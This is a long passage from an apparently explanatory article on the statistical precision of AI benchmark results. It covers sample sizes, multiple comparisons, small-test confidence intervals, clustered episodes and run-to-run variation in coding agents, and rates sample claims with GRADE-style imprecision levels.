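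| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information about a model's score. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor guide to precision.

These ratios apply to one model's score. In a paired comparison, a passage that is hard for both models cancels out, as a hard question does, and the interval widens only if some passages favor one model. Miller therefore gives a version of the formula that uses the question-by-question differences.

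On MGSM, the corrected paired interval runs from −6.1 to +0.7, which includes zero. Without the correction, it would run from about −4.6 to −0.8, and Dreadnought would appear significantly better.

### How many questions are enough?

With the usual 5% false-positive rate, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because the measured difference varies around the true one, a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference that a benchmark can reliably detect, its minimum detectable effect δ, is therefore 2.8 standard errors:

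δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V/n).

V is the variance of the difference on a single question. Solving for the number of questions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ², where V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B.

The first term of V, ω², measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. The other two terms are each model's run variance divided by the number of answers it gives per question.

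Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 3 points. Miller sets ω² at 1/9 and first assumes that the answers contain no randomness. The formula then gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But if each model gives one noisy answer per question, with a run variance of 1/6 as in another of the paper's examples, V rises to 4/9 and the tester needs about 3,900 questions. A benchmark with 1,000 questions could then reliably detect only differences of about 6 points. Repeated answers also lower the minimum detectable effect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, it falls from about 13 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten.

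Miller's value of 1/9 for ω² should be 1/12. Miller assumes success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. The item variance is then 1/12 for each model, so ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 would correspond to a correlation of one third. With the corrected value, the comparison requires about 730 questions without answer noise and 3,600 with it.

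Wang's regularity provides a check based on real models. If the paired variance is about p(1 − p), detecting a 3-point difference between two models that score around 50% takes about 2,200 questions, with one answer per question from each model. This is fewer than in Miller's noisy case but more than many benchmarks have.

The formula gives the benchmark counterpart of the optimal information size (OIS). It uses V and δ in place of the risk without treatment and the reduction in that risk. As with the OIS, testers should not take δ from the observed result.

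Miller's intervals imply that detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,000 questions on MATH, 630 on HumanEval and 650 clusters on MGSM. MATH has 5,000 questions, which is more than enough. HumanEval has about a quarter of the required questions, and MGSM has less than half of the required clusters.

### Where the analogy with trials fails

One reason Guyatt and colleagues gave in 2011 for distrusting small trials is that one group may by chance contain sicker patients than the other. This problem doesn't apply to benchmarks. Chu, Walter and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment and Implication of Prognostic Imbalance in Randomized Controlled Trials*, simulated how often such imbalances occur in trials. For a trait that half of all patients have, the two groups' shares differed by at least 5 percentage points in 42% of trials with 125 patients per group and in about 2% of trials with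 1,000 per group.

Two models that answer the same questions face the same mix of easy and hard ones, even if there are only ten. A larger benchmark is still necessary because ten questions may happen to suit one model better than the other, and because luck in the answers affects the comparison much more with so few questions.

The balance argument may be weaker than it looks, even for trials. In one simulated scenario, the trait multiplied a patient's risk by five, yet ordinary 95% intervals from trials with 25 to 125 patients per group still contained the true effect about 95% of the time. The wide intervals from small trials already seem to allow for chance imbalance. The better argument for the OIS is that lucky results attract attention. This applies equally to a developer who tries many benchmarks or model versions and announces the best result.

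GRADE's OIS check is triggered by a suspiciously large effect. This trigger also suits AI benchmarks poorly, because large differences between models are common. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a table of nine models whose scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. The best model made about two thirds fewer errors than the worst, and with 14,042 questions there is no reason to doubt that difference. For benchmarks, checking the sample size whenever the interval clears the threshold seems more sensible, however large the difference.

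### More than two models

Miller's method compares two models, but leaderboards often rank dozens. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes software that includes the unpaired and paired tests, and states that robust comparison of more than two models remains difficult. Each additional model adds more pairs to test, and each test can produce a false positive.

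Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models 2,000 times. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one "significant" difference in 19% of the simulations. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. Pairing the results by question made the standard errors smaller but did not change the uncorrected count of five. One of the three remaining differences just missed the cut-off in a different but equally defensible statistical model, with a p-value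 of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

Chandrahas found something similar with far more questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the MMLU ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have passed an uncorrected test. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to use an unpaired test. With question-by-question results, a paired test might show that some of the three are significant.

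Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect more as a leaderboard gets longer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests how well language models imitate survey respondents, includes a leaderboard of 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 respondents, the minimum detectable effect for one paired comparison is 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for all 666 pairs raises it to 0.48, and lowering it back to 0.28 would require almost three times as many respondents.

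The GRADE steps for imprecision include no such correction. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who chose two models in advance and compares only those, but too lenient for someone who picks the most striking gap from a leaderboard after seeing the results.

A more fundamental objection is that the usual standard errors leave out some of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. According to Wang, such work also examines variation from prompt wording and from the AI models that grade answers. If Miller's standard error for MATH were 40% too small, the corrected interval would run from about +0.3 to +4.7 and still exclude zero. If it were 60% too small, the interval would run from about −0.8 to +5.8 and include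 zero. A mathematics test with definite answers probably has less of this noise than a test that relies on an AI judge, so the 60% figure may be too high here.

### Who could set an MID for a benchmark score?

In medicine, the minimal important difference (MID) should reflect what matters to patients. A three-point difference on the MATH benchmark has no obvious value to anyone. Miller uses three points to illustrate the sample-size formula and doesn't argue that a difference of that size is important.

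The person who has to choose between the models is the best candidate to set the MID. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 tasks a month and spends $2 correcting each failure. An improvement of 3 points would prevent 300 failures a month and save $600. If the better model costs $600 a month more, the company's MID is 3 points. A company with costlier failures would have a smaller MID. Both companies would have to assume that a one-point gain on the benchmark means a one-point gain on their own tasks. Whether it does is a question of indirectness, not imprecision.

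The MID may also depend on the level of the scores. Increases from 65% to 68% and from 95% to 98% both prevent three failures per 100 tasks, but the first removes less than a tenth of all failures and the second more than half. That difference could matter a lot to someone deciding whether people still need to check every answer.

Developers could set an MID for their own decisions, such as the largest loss of accuracy they would accept to make a model cheaper to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method designed to measure such losses and fixes in advance how much two models can differ and still count as equivalent.

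The makers of a benchmark are in a weaker position, because they don't know what users will do with the scores. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers who lack evidence about patients' values to use zero as the threshold and leave the MID to decision makers. Benchmark makers could do the same.

### Rating the three differences

The ratings below start from high certainty and account only for imprecision. They treat each benchmark as a separate comparison chosen in advance. The first set uses a threshold of zero. This still requires a rough idea of the MID, because Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) propose switching to a claim of "little or no difference" when the estimate is below the smallest plausible MID. If that MID is 1 point, none of the three estimates is small enough to require the switch. The second set uses an illustrative MID of 3 points. The sample column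 compares each benchmark's sample size with the size needed to detect a 3-point difference.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Claim | 95% interval | Crosses threshold? | Large enough sample? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0 | Galleon is better | +1.2 to +3.8 | No | Yes | 0 |
| HumanEval | 0 | Dreadnought is better | −7.2 to +1.0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| MGSM | 0 | Dreadnought is better | −6.1 to +0.7 | Yes | No | 1 |
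| MATH | 3 | Little or no difference | +1.2 to +3.8 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| HumanEval | 3 | Dreadnought is better by an important amount | −7.2 to +1.0 | Yes | No | 2 |
| MGSM | 3 | Little or no difference | −6.1 to +0.7 | Yes | No | 2 |

With zero as the threshold, HumanEval and MGSM lose only one level, because neither interval includes an important lead for Galleon.

Taking off a second level for these benchmarks at an MID of 3 is a judgment call. The usual reason for taking off two levels is that the interval includes important differences in both directions, and neither interval does. But Zeng and colleagues also recommend considering two levels when one end of the interval would lead to a very different conclusion from the estimate. On HumanEval, almost half of the interval lies on the opposite side of the threshold from the estimate, and the interval includes a small lead for Galleon.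 On MGSM, the interval includes a lead for Dreadnought of twice the MID. "Likely" would be too strong for either claim, and "may" seems about right. A stricter reading of *Core GRADE 2* would justify taking off only one level.

Dreadnought's leads on HumanEval and MGSM are almost the same size, 3.1 and 2.7 points, but they result in opposite claims because one is above the MID and the other is below it. Both ratings have low certainty, so neither claim has much support.

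On MATH, both the claim and its certainty rating depend on the threshold. Galleon is better with high certainty when the threshold is zero, but with an MID of 3 points, its lead is too small to matter, with moderate certainty. If the MID is 1 point, the whole interval lies above the threshold, so Galleon has an important lead with high certainty. The lead is still important with an MID of 2 points, but the certainty is moderate. If the MID is 4 points, the whole interval lies below the threshold, so there is little or no difference, again with high certainty.

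## Tests with only tens of items

Many tests for AI agents are much smaller than the benchmarks in Miller's example. A tool-use test from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has only 20 questions. The model gets 26 tools, one for each letter, and has to spell out strings by calling the tools in order. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated 95% intervals for several models on this test. With the usual formula, some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

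The CLT in the title is the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, which justifies adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. With 20 results, the approximation can be poor.

### Why expert-made tests are small

Good questions on specialized work are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or almost $4,000 per contract. More than 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath, which had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, consists of 75 competitions. The AIME, a mathematics contest that developers often use as a benchmark, has 15 problems.

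A benchmark with thousands of questions can have the same problem when it is split into separate scores for dozens of subjects. Each of those scores needs its own interval.

### Where the usual interval fails

If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the observed score p is 1 and the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero. The confidence interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never fails. The same problem occurs when the score is 0%. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling from 20 correct answers can only produce correct answers.

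Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to measure the coverage of the usual 95% interval, meaning the share of intervals that contain a model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. That made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. Coverage was well below 95% on the smallest tests and still only 92.5% with 100 questions.

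Most of that last shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, which produce intervals with no width that miss the true value. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every score from 0 to n on a test with n questions is equally likely, so 2 in every n + 1 tests have this problem. That is 2% of tests with 100 questions, 18% with 10 and 50% with 3.

The formula's reliability therefore depends heavily on the model's true accuracy. On a 20-question test, the interval contains the true accuracy 96% of the time for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, but only 64% of the time for one whose true accuracy is 95%, mainly because the more accurate model gets a perfect score more than a third of the time. Developers are often most interested in models near the top of the scale, where the formula is least reliable.

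### The Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, asks which true accuracies are compatible with the observed score. It includes every value that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, but calculates the standard error from that value instead of from the score. Solving for the two end points gives

[p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. For a perfect score, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). With 20 correct answers out of 20, that is 20/23.84, or 83.9%.

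The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior distribution in which every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After S correct answers out of n, the plausible values follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions:

Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S).

The 95% credible interval leaves 2.5% of this distribution at each end. For 20 correct out of 20, the distribution is Beta(21, 1), so the probability that the true accuracy is below x is x²¹. Setting x²¹ equal to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 83.9% again.

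| Correct out of 20 | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38.5% to 81.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% | 38.4% to 78.2% |
| 19 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Both methods came close to 95% coverage in the simulations, even on the smallest tests. The Bayesian method had an advantage, because the true accuracies came from the same even distribution that its prior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, its coverage moved further from 95%, often because the intervals were too wide, but was generally still at least as good as the usual formula's. The Wilson interval can also miss 95%, with coverage of 92% on 20 questions for the model with a true accuracy of 95%.

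Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula is adequate when its assumptions hold, but they point out that nobody can easily say in advance how many questions are enough. They add that the alternatives take a few lines of code and do no worse on large tests. For a single score on independent questions, there seems to be no good reason to keep the usual formula.

### Small tests with clusters or two models

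Choosing a method is harder when questions come in groups. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends also needs a lot of data, and in the simulations its intervals were too narrow on small tests. The only method with the right coverage at every test size was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy, scattered around the AI model's overall accuracy, and estimates from the data how much the groups differ.

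Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems in comparisons between two models. The usual interval for a difference was too narrow on small tests, whether or not the models had answered the same questions. Fisher's exact test, a traditional method for small samples, gave intervals that were too wide. Bayesian intervals performed well for unpaired results and better than the alternatives for paired ones.

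The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better than the other. If one model gets 20 out of 20 questions right and another gets 18, and the scores are treated as unrelated, there is an 88% probability that the first has the higher true accuracy. Many people would find this probability easier to use than an interval, though its value depends on the prior.

### Fifty questions from a large benchmark

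Some developers save time and money by using only a small part of a large benchmark. Researchers can check such a small test against the full benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) did this in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, using the stored answers of hundreds of models. They looked for the smallest difference between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which the small version ranked the models correctly at least 80% of the time.

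With 50 randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions, that difference was 6.3 points after 50 trials (plus or minus 1.3) and 6.6 points after 100 (plus or minus 0.9). With 100 questions it was 4.4 points. The difference fell to 2 points or less at about 250 questions.

Getting the order right 80% of the time is a lenient standard because it requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors. Detecting a statistically significant difference with 80% power requires 2.8 standard errors. By that stricter standard, a 50-question test could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

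Choosing questions carefully helps when a test has very few. Anchor Points, a method that picks questions whose results best represent the others, needed models to differ by only about 4 points to rank them reliably with 50 questions. Yauney and colleagues conclude that even 10 well-chosen questions can give a rough idea of a model's ability. But no method they tested could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro with 10 questions. Among 32 models of about the same size, 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less, which was too little for any method to rank them reliably with 25 questions.

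These selection methods also need a large benchmark to choose from and many earlier models' answers to its questions, so someone who pays experts to write 50 new questions can't use them.

### Thirty-seven questions and five people

Comparing a model with people adds a second small sample, the people themselves. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turned a detective board game into a test with 37 questions about 11 cases. Five computer science undergraduates and the models played all the cases. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 3, and the overall score rewarded both a correct final answer and reaching it early. GPT-5 scored 2.10, while the students averaged 1.43 and the best of them scored 1.80.

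Leelawat and Griffin estimated that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile of people, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve. They then used bootstrapping to see how much of the uncertainty came from the people, the questions and the repeated runs.

| Source of uncertainty | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (percentile) | 98 | 53 |
| People only | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions only | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
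| Runs only | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

The interval for GPT-4.1 covers almost the whole scale, so the test gives very little evidence about whether that model is better or worse than an average student. More runs would hardly narrow either model's interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the people and the questions.

Even the interval for GPT-5 is probably too narrow. Bootstrapped intervals had poor coverage in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, and five people is a very small sample to redraw from. The estimate of GPT-5's rank also depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the data show only that GPT-5 outscored all five people. The Wilson interval for the share of such people it would outscore starts at 57%, before allowing for the choice of questions or variation between runs.

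### One hundred episodes on ten tasks

A test can also look larger than it is if it repeats the same tasks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported how well language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had ten scored attempts at each of ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

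If the 100 episodes were independent, the Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra would run from 51% to 70%. But the results depended heavily on the task. The model succeeded every time at the piano, the abacus, the conveyor and navigation, and never at the laundry. After one or two episodes of each of these tasks, the other eight or nine added little information about how the model would do on a different task.

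The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results within a task agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on inconsistent agents, explains the calculation, which divides the variance between tasks by the total variance. A value of 0 means that the task makes no difference, and 1 means that every episode of a task has the same result. The effective sample size is then

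effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of episodes per task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the denominator the design effect and recommends the same correction for safety tests.

Five tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, and the other five account for 21. If those 21 were spread evenly, ρ would be about 0.46, and an uneven spread would make it higher. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 100 episodes provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens to between 39% and 80%, and even that may be too narrow because there are only ten tasks.

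Running more episodes per task would barely help. As m grows, the effective number of episodes per task approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, so ten tasks are equivalent to at most 20 independent episodes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to repeated attempts at one problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the effect in language models that judge whether an answer is correct. On one benchmark, ten judgments of the same answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

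Much larger tests can also be equivalent to far fewer independent questions than they contain. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, come from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.9, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Three leading models with scores within a point of each other were statistically indistinguishable.

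The correction is appropriate only for claims about household and industrial tasks in general. For these ten tasks alone, the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is about 54% to 68%, narrower than the one for 100 independent episodes. However, this interval leaves out chance differences in the quality of a model's notes. Each model practiced a task five times and wrote notes, and all ten scored episodes of that task started from copies of the same notes. Bad notes could lower a model's results in all ten, so repeating the whole experiment might change the scores by more than the interval indicates.

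### Do large gaps need large samples?

Small tests can be good enough when the gap between two models is large. By Wang's rule of thumb, detecting a 20-point difference between models that score around 50% takes about 50 questions. If one model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly and another answers only 10 correctly, all ten disagreements favor the first model. If the models were equally good, ten disagreements would all favor the same model only about 2 times in 1,000.

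But GRADE's warning about large effects in small samples applies if the 20 points come from the test itself. Suppose two models score around 50% and truly differ by only 5 points. On a 20-question test, the observed difference has to be about 22 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result that favors the better model exaggerates the true difference at least fourfold. Such a result occurs about 6.5% of the time. A developer who ran ten independent tests of this kind would have about an even chance of getting at least one such result, and could publish only that one.

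Large differences between AI models are common, so a large gap on a small test is more believable than a large effect in a small drug trial. If the developer chose the test in advance and ran no others, a very large gap is good evidence that the higher-scoring model is better, but a poor estimate of how much better.

### Rating the small tests

The ratings below again account only for imprecision. For a claim about a single score, a sample counts as large enough if it could reliably detect a true score 10 points above the threshold. This takes about 110 independent questions with a threshold of 80%, and about 190 with a threshold of 50%. The second result in the table is a hypothetical example in which one model leads another by 6 points on 50 MMLU-Pro questions, and both score around 35%.

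| Result | Claim | Threshold | 95% interval | Crosses threshold? | Large enough sample? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 correct out of 20 | Accuracy is above 80% | 80% | 84% to 100% | No | No | 1 |
| The same | Accuracy is above 90% | 90% | 84% to 100% | Yes | No | 1 |
| 6-point lead on 50 questions | The leading model is better | 0 | −7 to +19 points | Yes | No | 2 |
| GPT-5, detective test | Better than the average person | 50th percentile | 86th to 100th | No | No | 1 |
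| The same | In the top 5% of people | 95th percentile | 86th to 100th | Yes | No | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, detective test | About average | 25th and 75th percentiles | 0 to 91st | Yes, both | No | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, robot test | Succeeds more than half the time on these ten tasks | 50% | 54% to 68% | No | Yes | 0 |
| The same | Succeeds more than half the time on such tasks in general | 50% | 39% to 80% | Yes | No | 1 |
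| GPT-6.2 Astra's 18-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 | Better at such tasks in general | 0 | −5 to +41 points | Yes | No | 1 |

The imaginary 6-point lead drops two levels because, with an MID of 3 points, the interval includes an important lead for either model.

Showing that a model beats the average person by half a standard deviation on the detective test would take about 31 people. Five people is less than 30% of that, so the GRADE cut-offs allow lowering certainty by a second level for the claim that GPT-5 is better than average. One level seems enough, because GPT-5 outscored every student and "likely better than average" is a fair description. The claim that GPT-5 is in the top 5% loses a second level because it depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. For GPT-4.1, *GRADE Guidance 34* would even allow lowering certainty by three levels.

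The interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's lead assumes that each model's 100 episodes give as much information as 18 independent ones, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. A higher correlation would narrow the interval, possibly enough to exclude zero. One level is enough if a 5-point lead for Claude Fable 5.2 would be too small to matter. For these ten tasks alone, treating all the episodes as independent gives an interval from about +4 to +32 points, which is much stronger evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra did better on them.

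## Running the same coding agent ten times

A coding agent is a language model working inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. Researchers often test agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent edits a project's code, and automated tests check whether it solved the issue. Developers usually report pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. Most estimate it from a single run.

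For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of 12 set-ups, making 60,000 attempts in all. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, zero and the value each model's developer suggests. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The team wrote the minimal nano-agent scaffold, while R2E-Gym has more features. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

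| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, at its suggested temperature, scored from 31.6% to 37.0%.

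Suppose a developer makes a change that has no effect, then compares one run of the old version with one run of the new. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the new version will score at least 2 points higher about 17% of the time. Publishing the best of several runs is even more misleading, because the best of ten runs is on average 2.3 points above the agent's true score on these tasks.

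### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

Runs of the same coding agent can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). This is because the calculation behind that choice varies slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

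Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing a different text in each, and it may then run different commands and get different results. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at the suggested temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. Both are very early in an attempt that runs to thousands of tokens.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a tool for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

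The paper suggests that longer tasks will amplify such differences. That is plausible, but the experiment used only one benchmark, and two runs that diverge early can still both succeed.

The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero than at the suggested temperature in four of the six pairs of set-ups, and the same in the other two. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. A measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7. The data therefore show that plenty of variation remains at temperature zero, but not that temperature zero increases it. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, which supports Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

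### Run error and item error

DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% with R2E-Gym. For one run over 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a total standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 percentage points. This combines random error from two sources, variation between runs and the choice of tasks. Based on the repeated runs, the standard error from variation between runs is 1.5 points. Because variances add, the standard error from the choice of tasks is √(2.1² − 1.5²), which is also about 1.5 points.

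More runs reduce only the first part. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval in percentage points.

| Runs | For these 500 tasks only | For new tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 |

Ten runs narrow the interval by two thirds for a claim about only these 500 tasks, but by only a quarter for a claim about similar tasks in general. Further runs barely narrow the interval for the general claim. The figures in the right-hand column may understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the tasks were independent, and many of the tasks come from the same few projects.

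### How many runs does a 2-point gain need?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison of two agents needs. With σ as the standard deviation between runs and Δ as the difference to detect, the number of runs for each agent, at the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, is

runs = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]².

With a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points, about the median of the 12 set-ups, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. The number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gain ranges from 8 at the lowest standard deviation in the study to 51 at the highest.

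The formula assumes that run scores follow a bell curve. A statistical test found no significant departure from a bell curve in 11 of the 12 set-ups, although ten runs are too few to detect a modest one. The formula also treats σ as known in advance. Estimating σ from the same runs would require about one more run per agent.

A more important assumption is that the 500 tasks are fixed. The calculation contains no item error, so 9 runs are enough to show that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but not necessarily on other coding tasks. (The formula is also unpaired, but this does no harm. On a fixed set of tasks, one agent's luck is unrelated to the other's, so pairing has nothing to remove.)

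For the wider claim, the sample-size formula for comparing two models also includes how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task. That variation depends on how closely the agents' chances of success on each task are correlated. The next table uses DeepSWE-preview's figures and assumes a correlation of either 0.9, which might suit two versions of one agent, or 0.5, which might suit two unrelated agents.

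| Runs of each agent | Smallest detectable gain, these 500 tasks | New tasks, correlation 0.9 | New tasks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |

If the agents are unrelated, no number of runs on 500 tasks can reliably detect a general advantage of 2 points.

Miller's example with 198 questions has the same kind of floor. Ten answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but unlimited answers would cut it only to 6.6. With the corrected variance of 1/12, these figures are about 12.9, 6.8 and 5.7. Repetition helps a lot in this example because Miller assumes a run variance twice the item variance, whereas for DeepSWE-preview the two are about equal.

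### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs can also answer different questions about an agent. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. For example, an agent that succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts has 45 possible pairs of attempts. At least one attempt succeeds in 35 of them and both succeed in 10, so pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%. Averaging over tasks gives the score for the benchmark.

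| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Someone who can check the results and keep a good one may care most about pass@5. Pass^5 is more relevant for an agent that works unsupervised and has to succeed every time.

Bjarnason and colleagues call these measures optimistic and pessimistic bounds, which makes them easy to mistake for the ends of a confidence interval. The range from 15.5% to 52.9% shows how inconsistent the agent is rather than the uncertainty in the 34.4%, so it would stay just as wide after a thousand runs. Both measures also have random error, so each needs its own confidence interval.

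### Later studies with repeated runs

Other 2026 studies found very different amounts of variation. This table compares them by the share of tasks on which two identical runs give different outcomes, which is on average twice the run variance. The figures come from published counts, except the last, which follows from the standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Model and type of task | Tasks | Runs | Different outcome in two runs |
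|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, using a computer | 50 | 5 | 1.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7, web development | 980 | 2 | 11.5% |
| GLM-5, web development | 820 | 2 | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, operations research | 107 | 3 | 21% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, fixing software | 500 | 10 | 23% |

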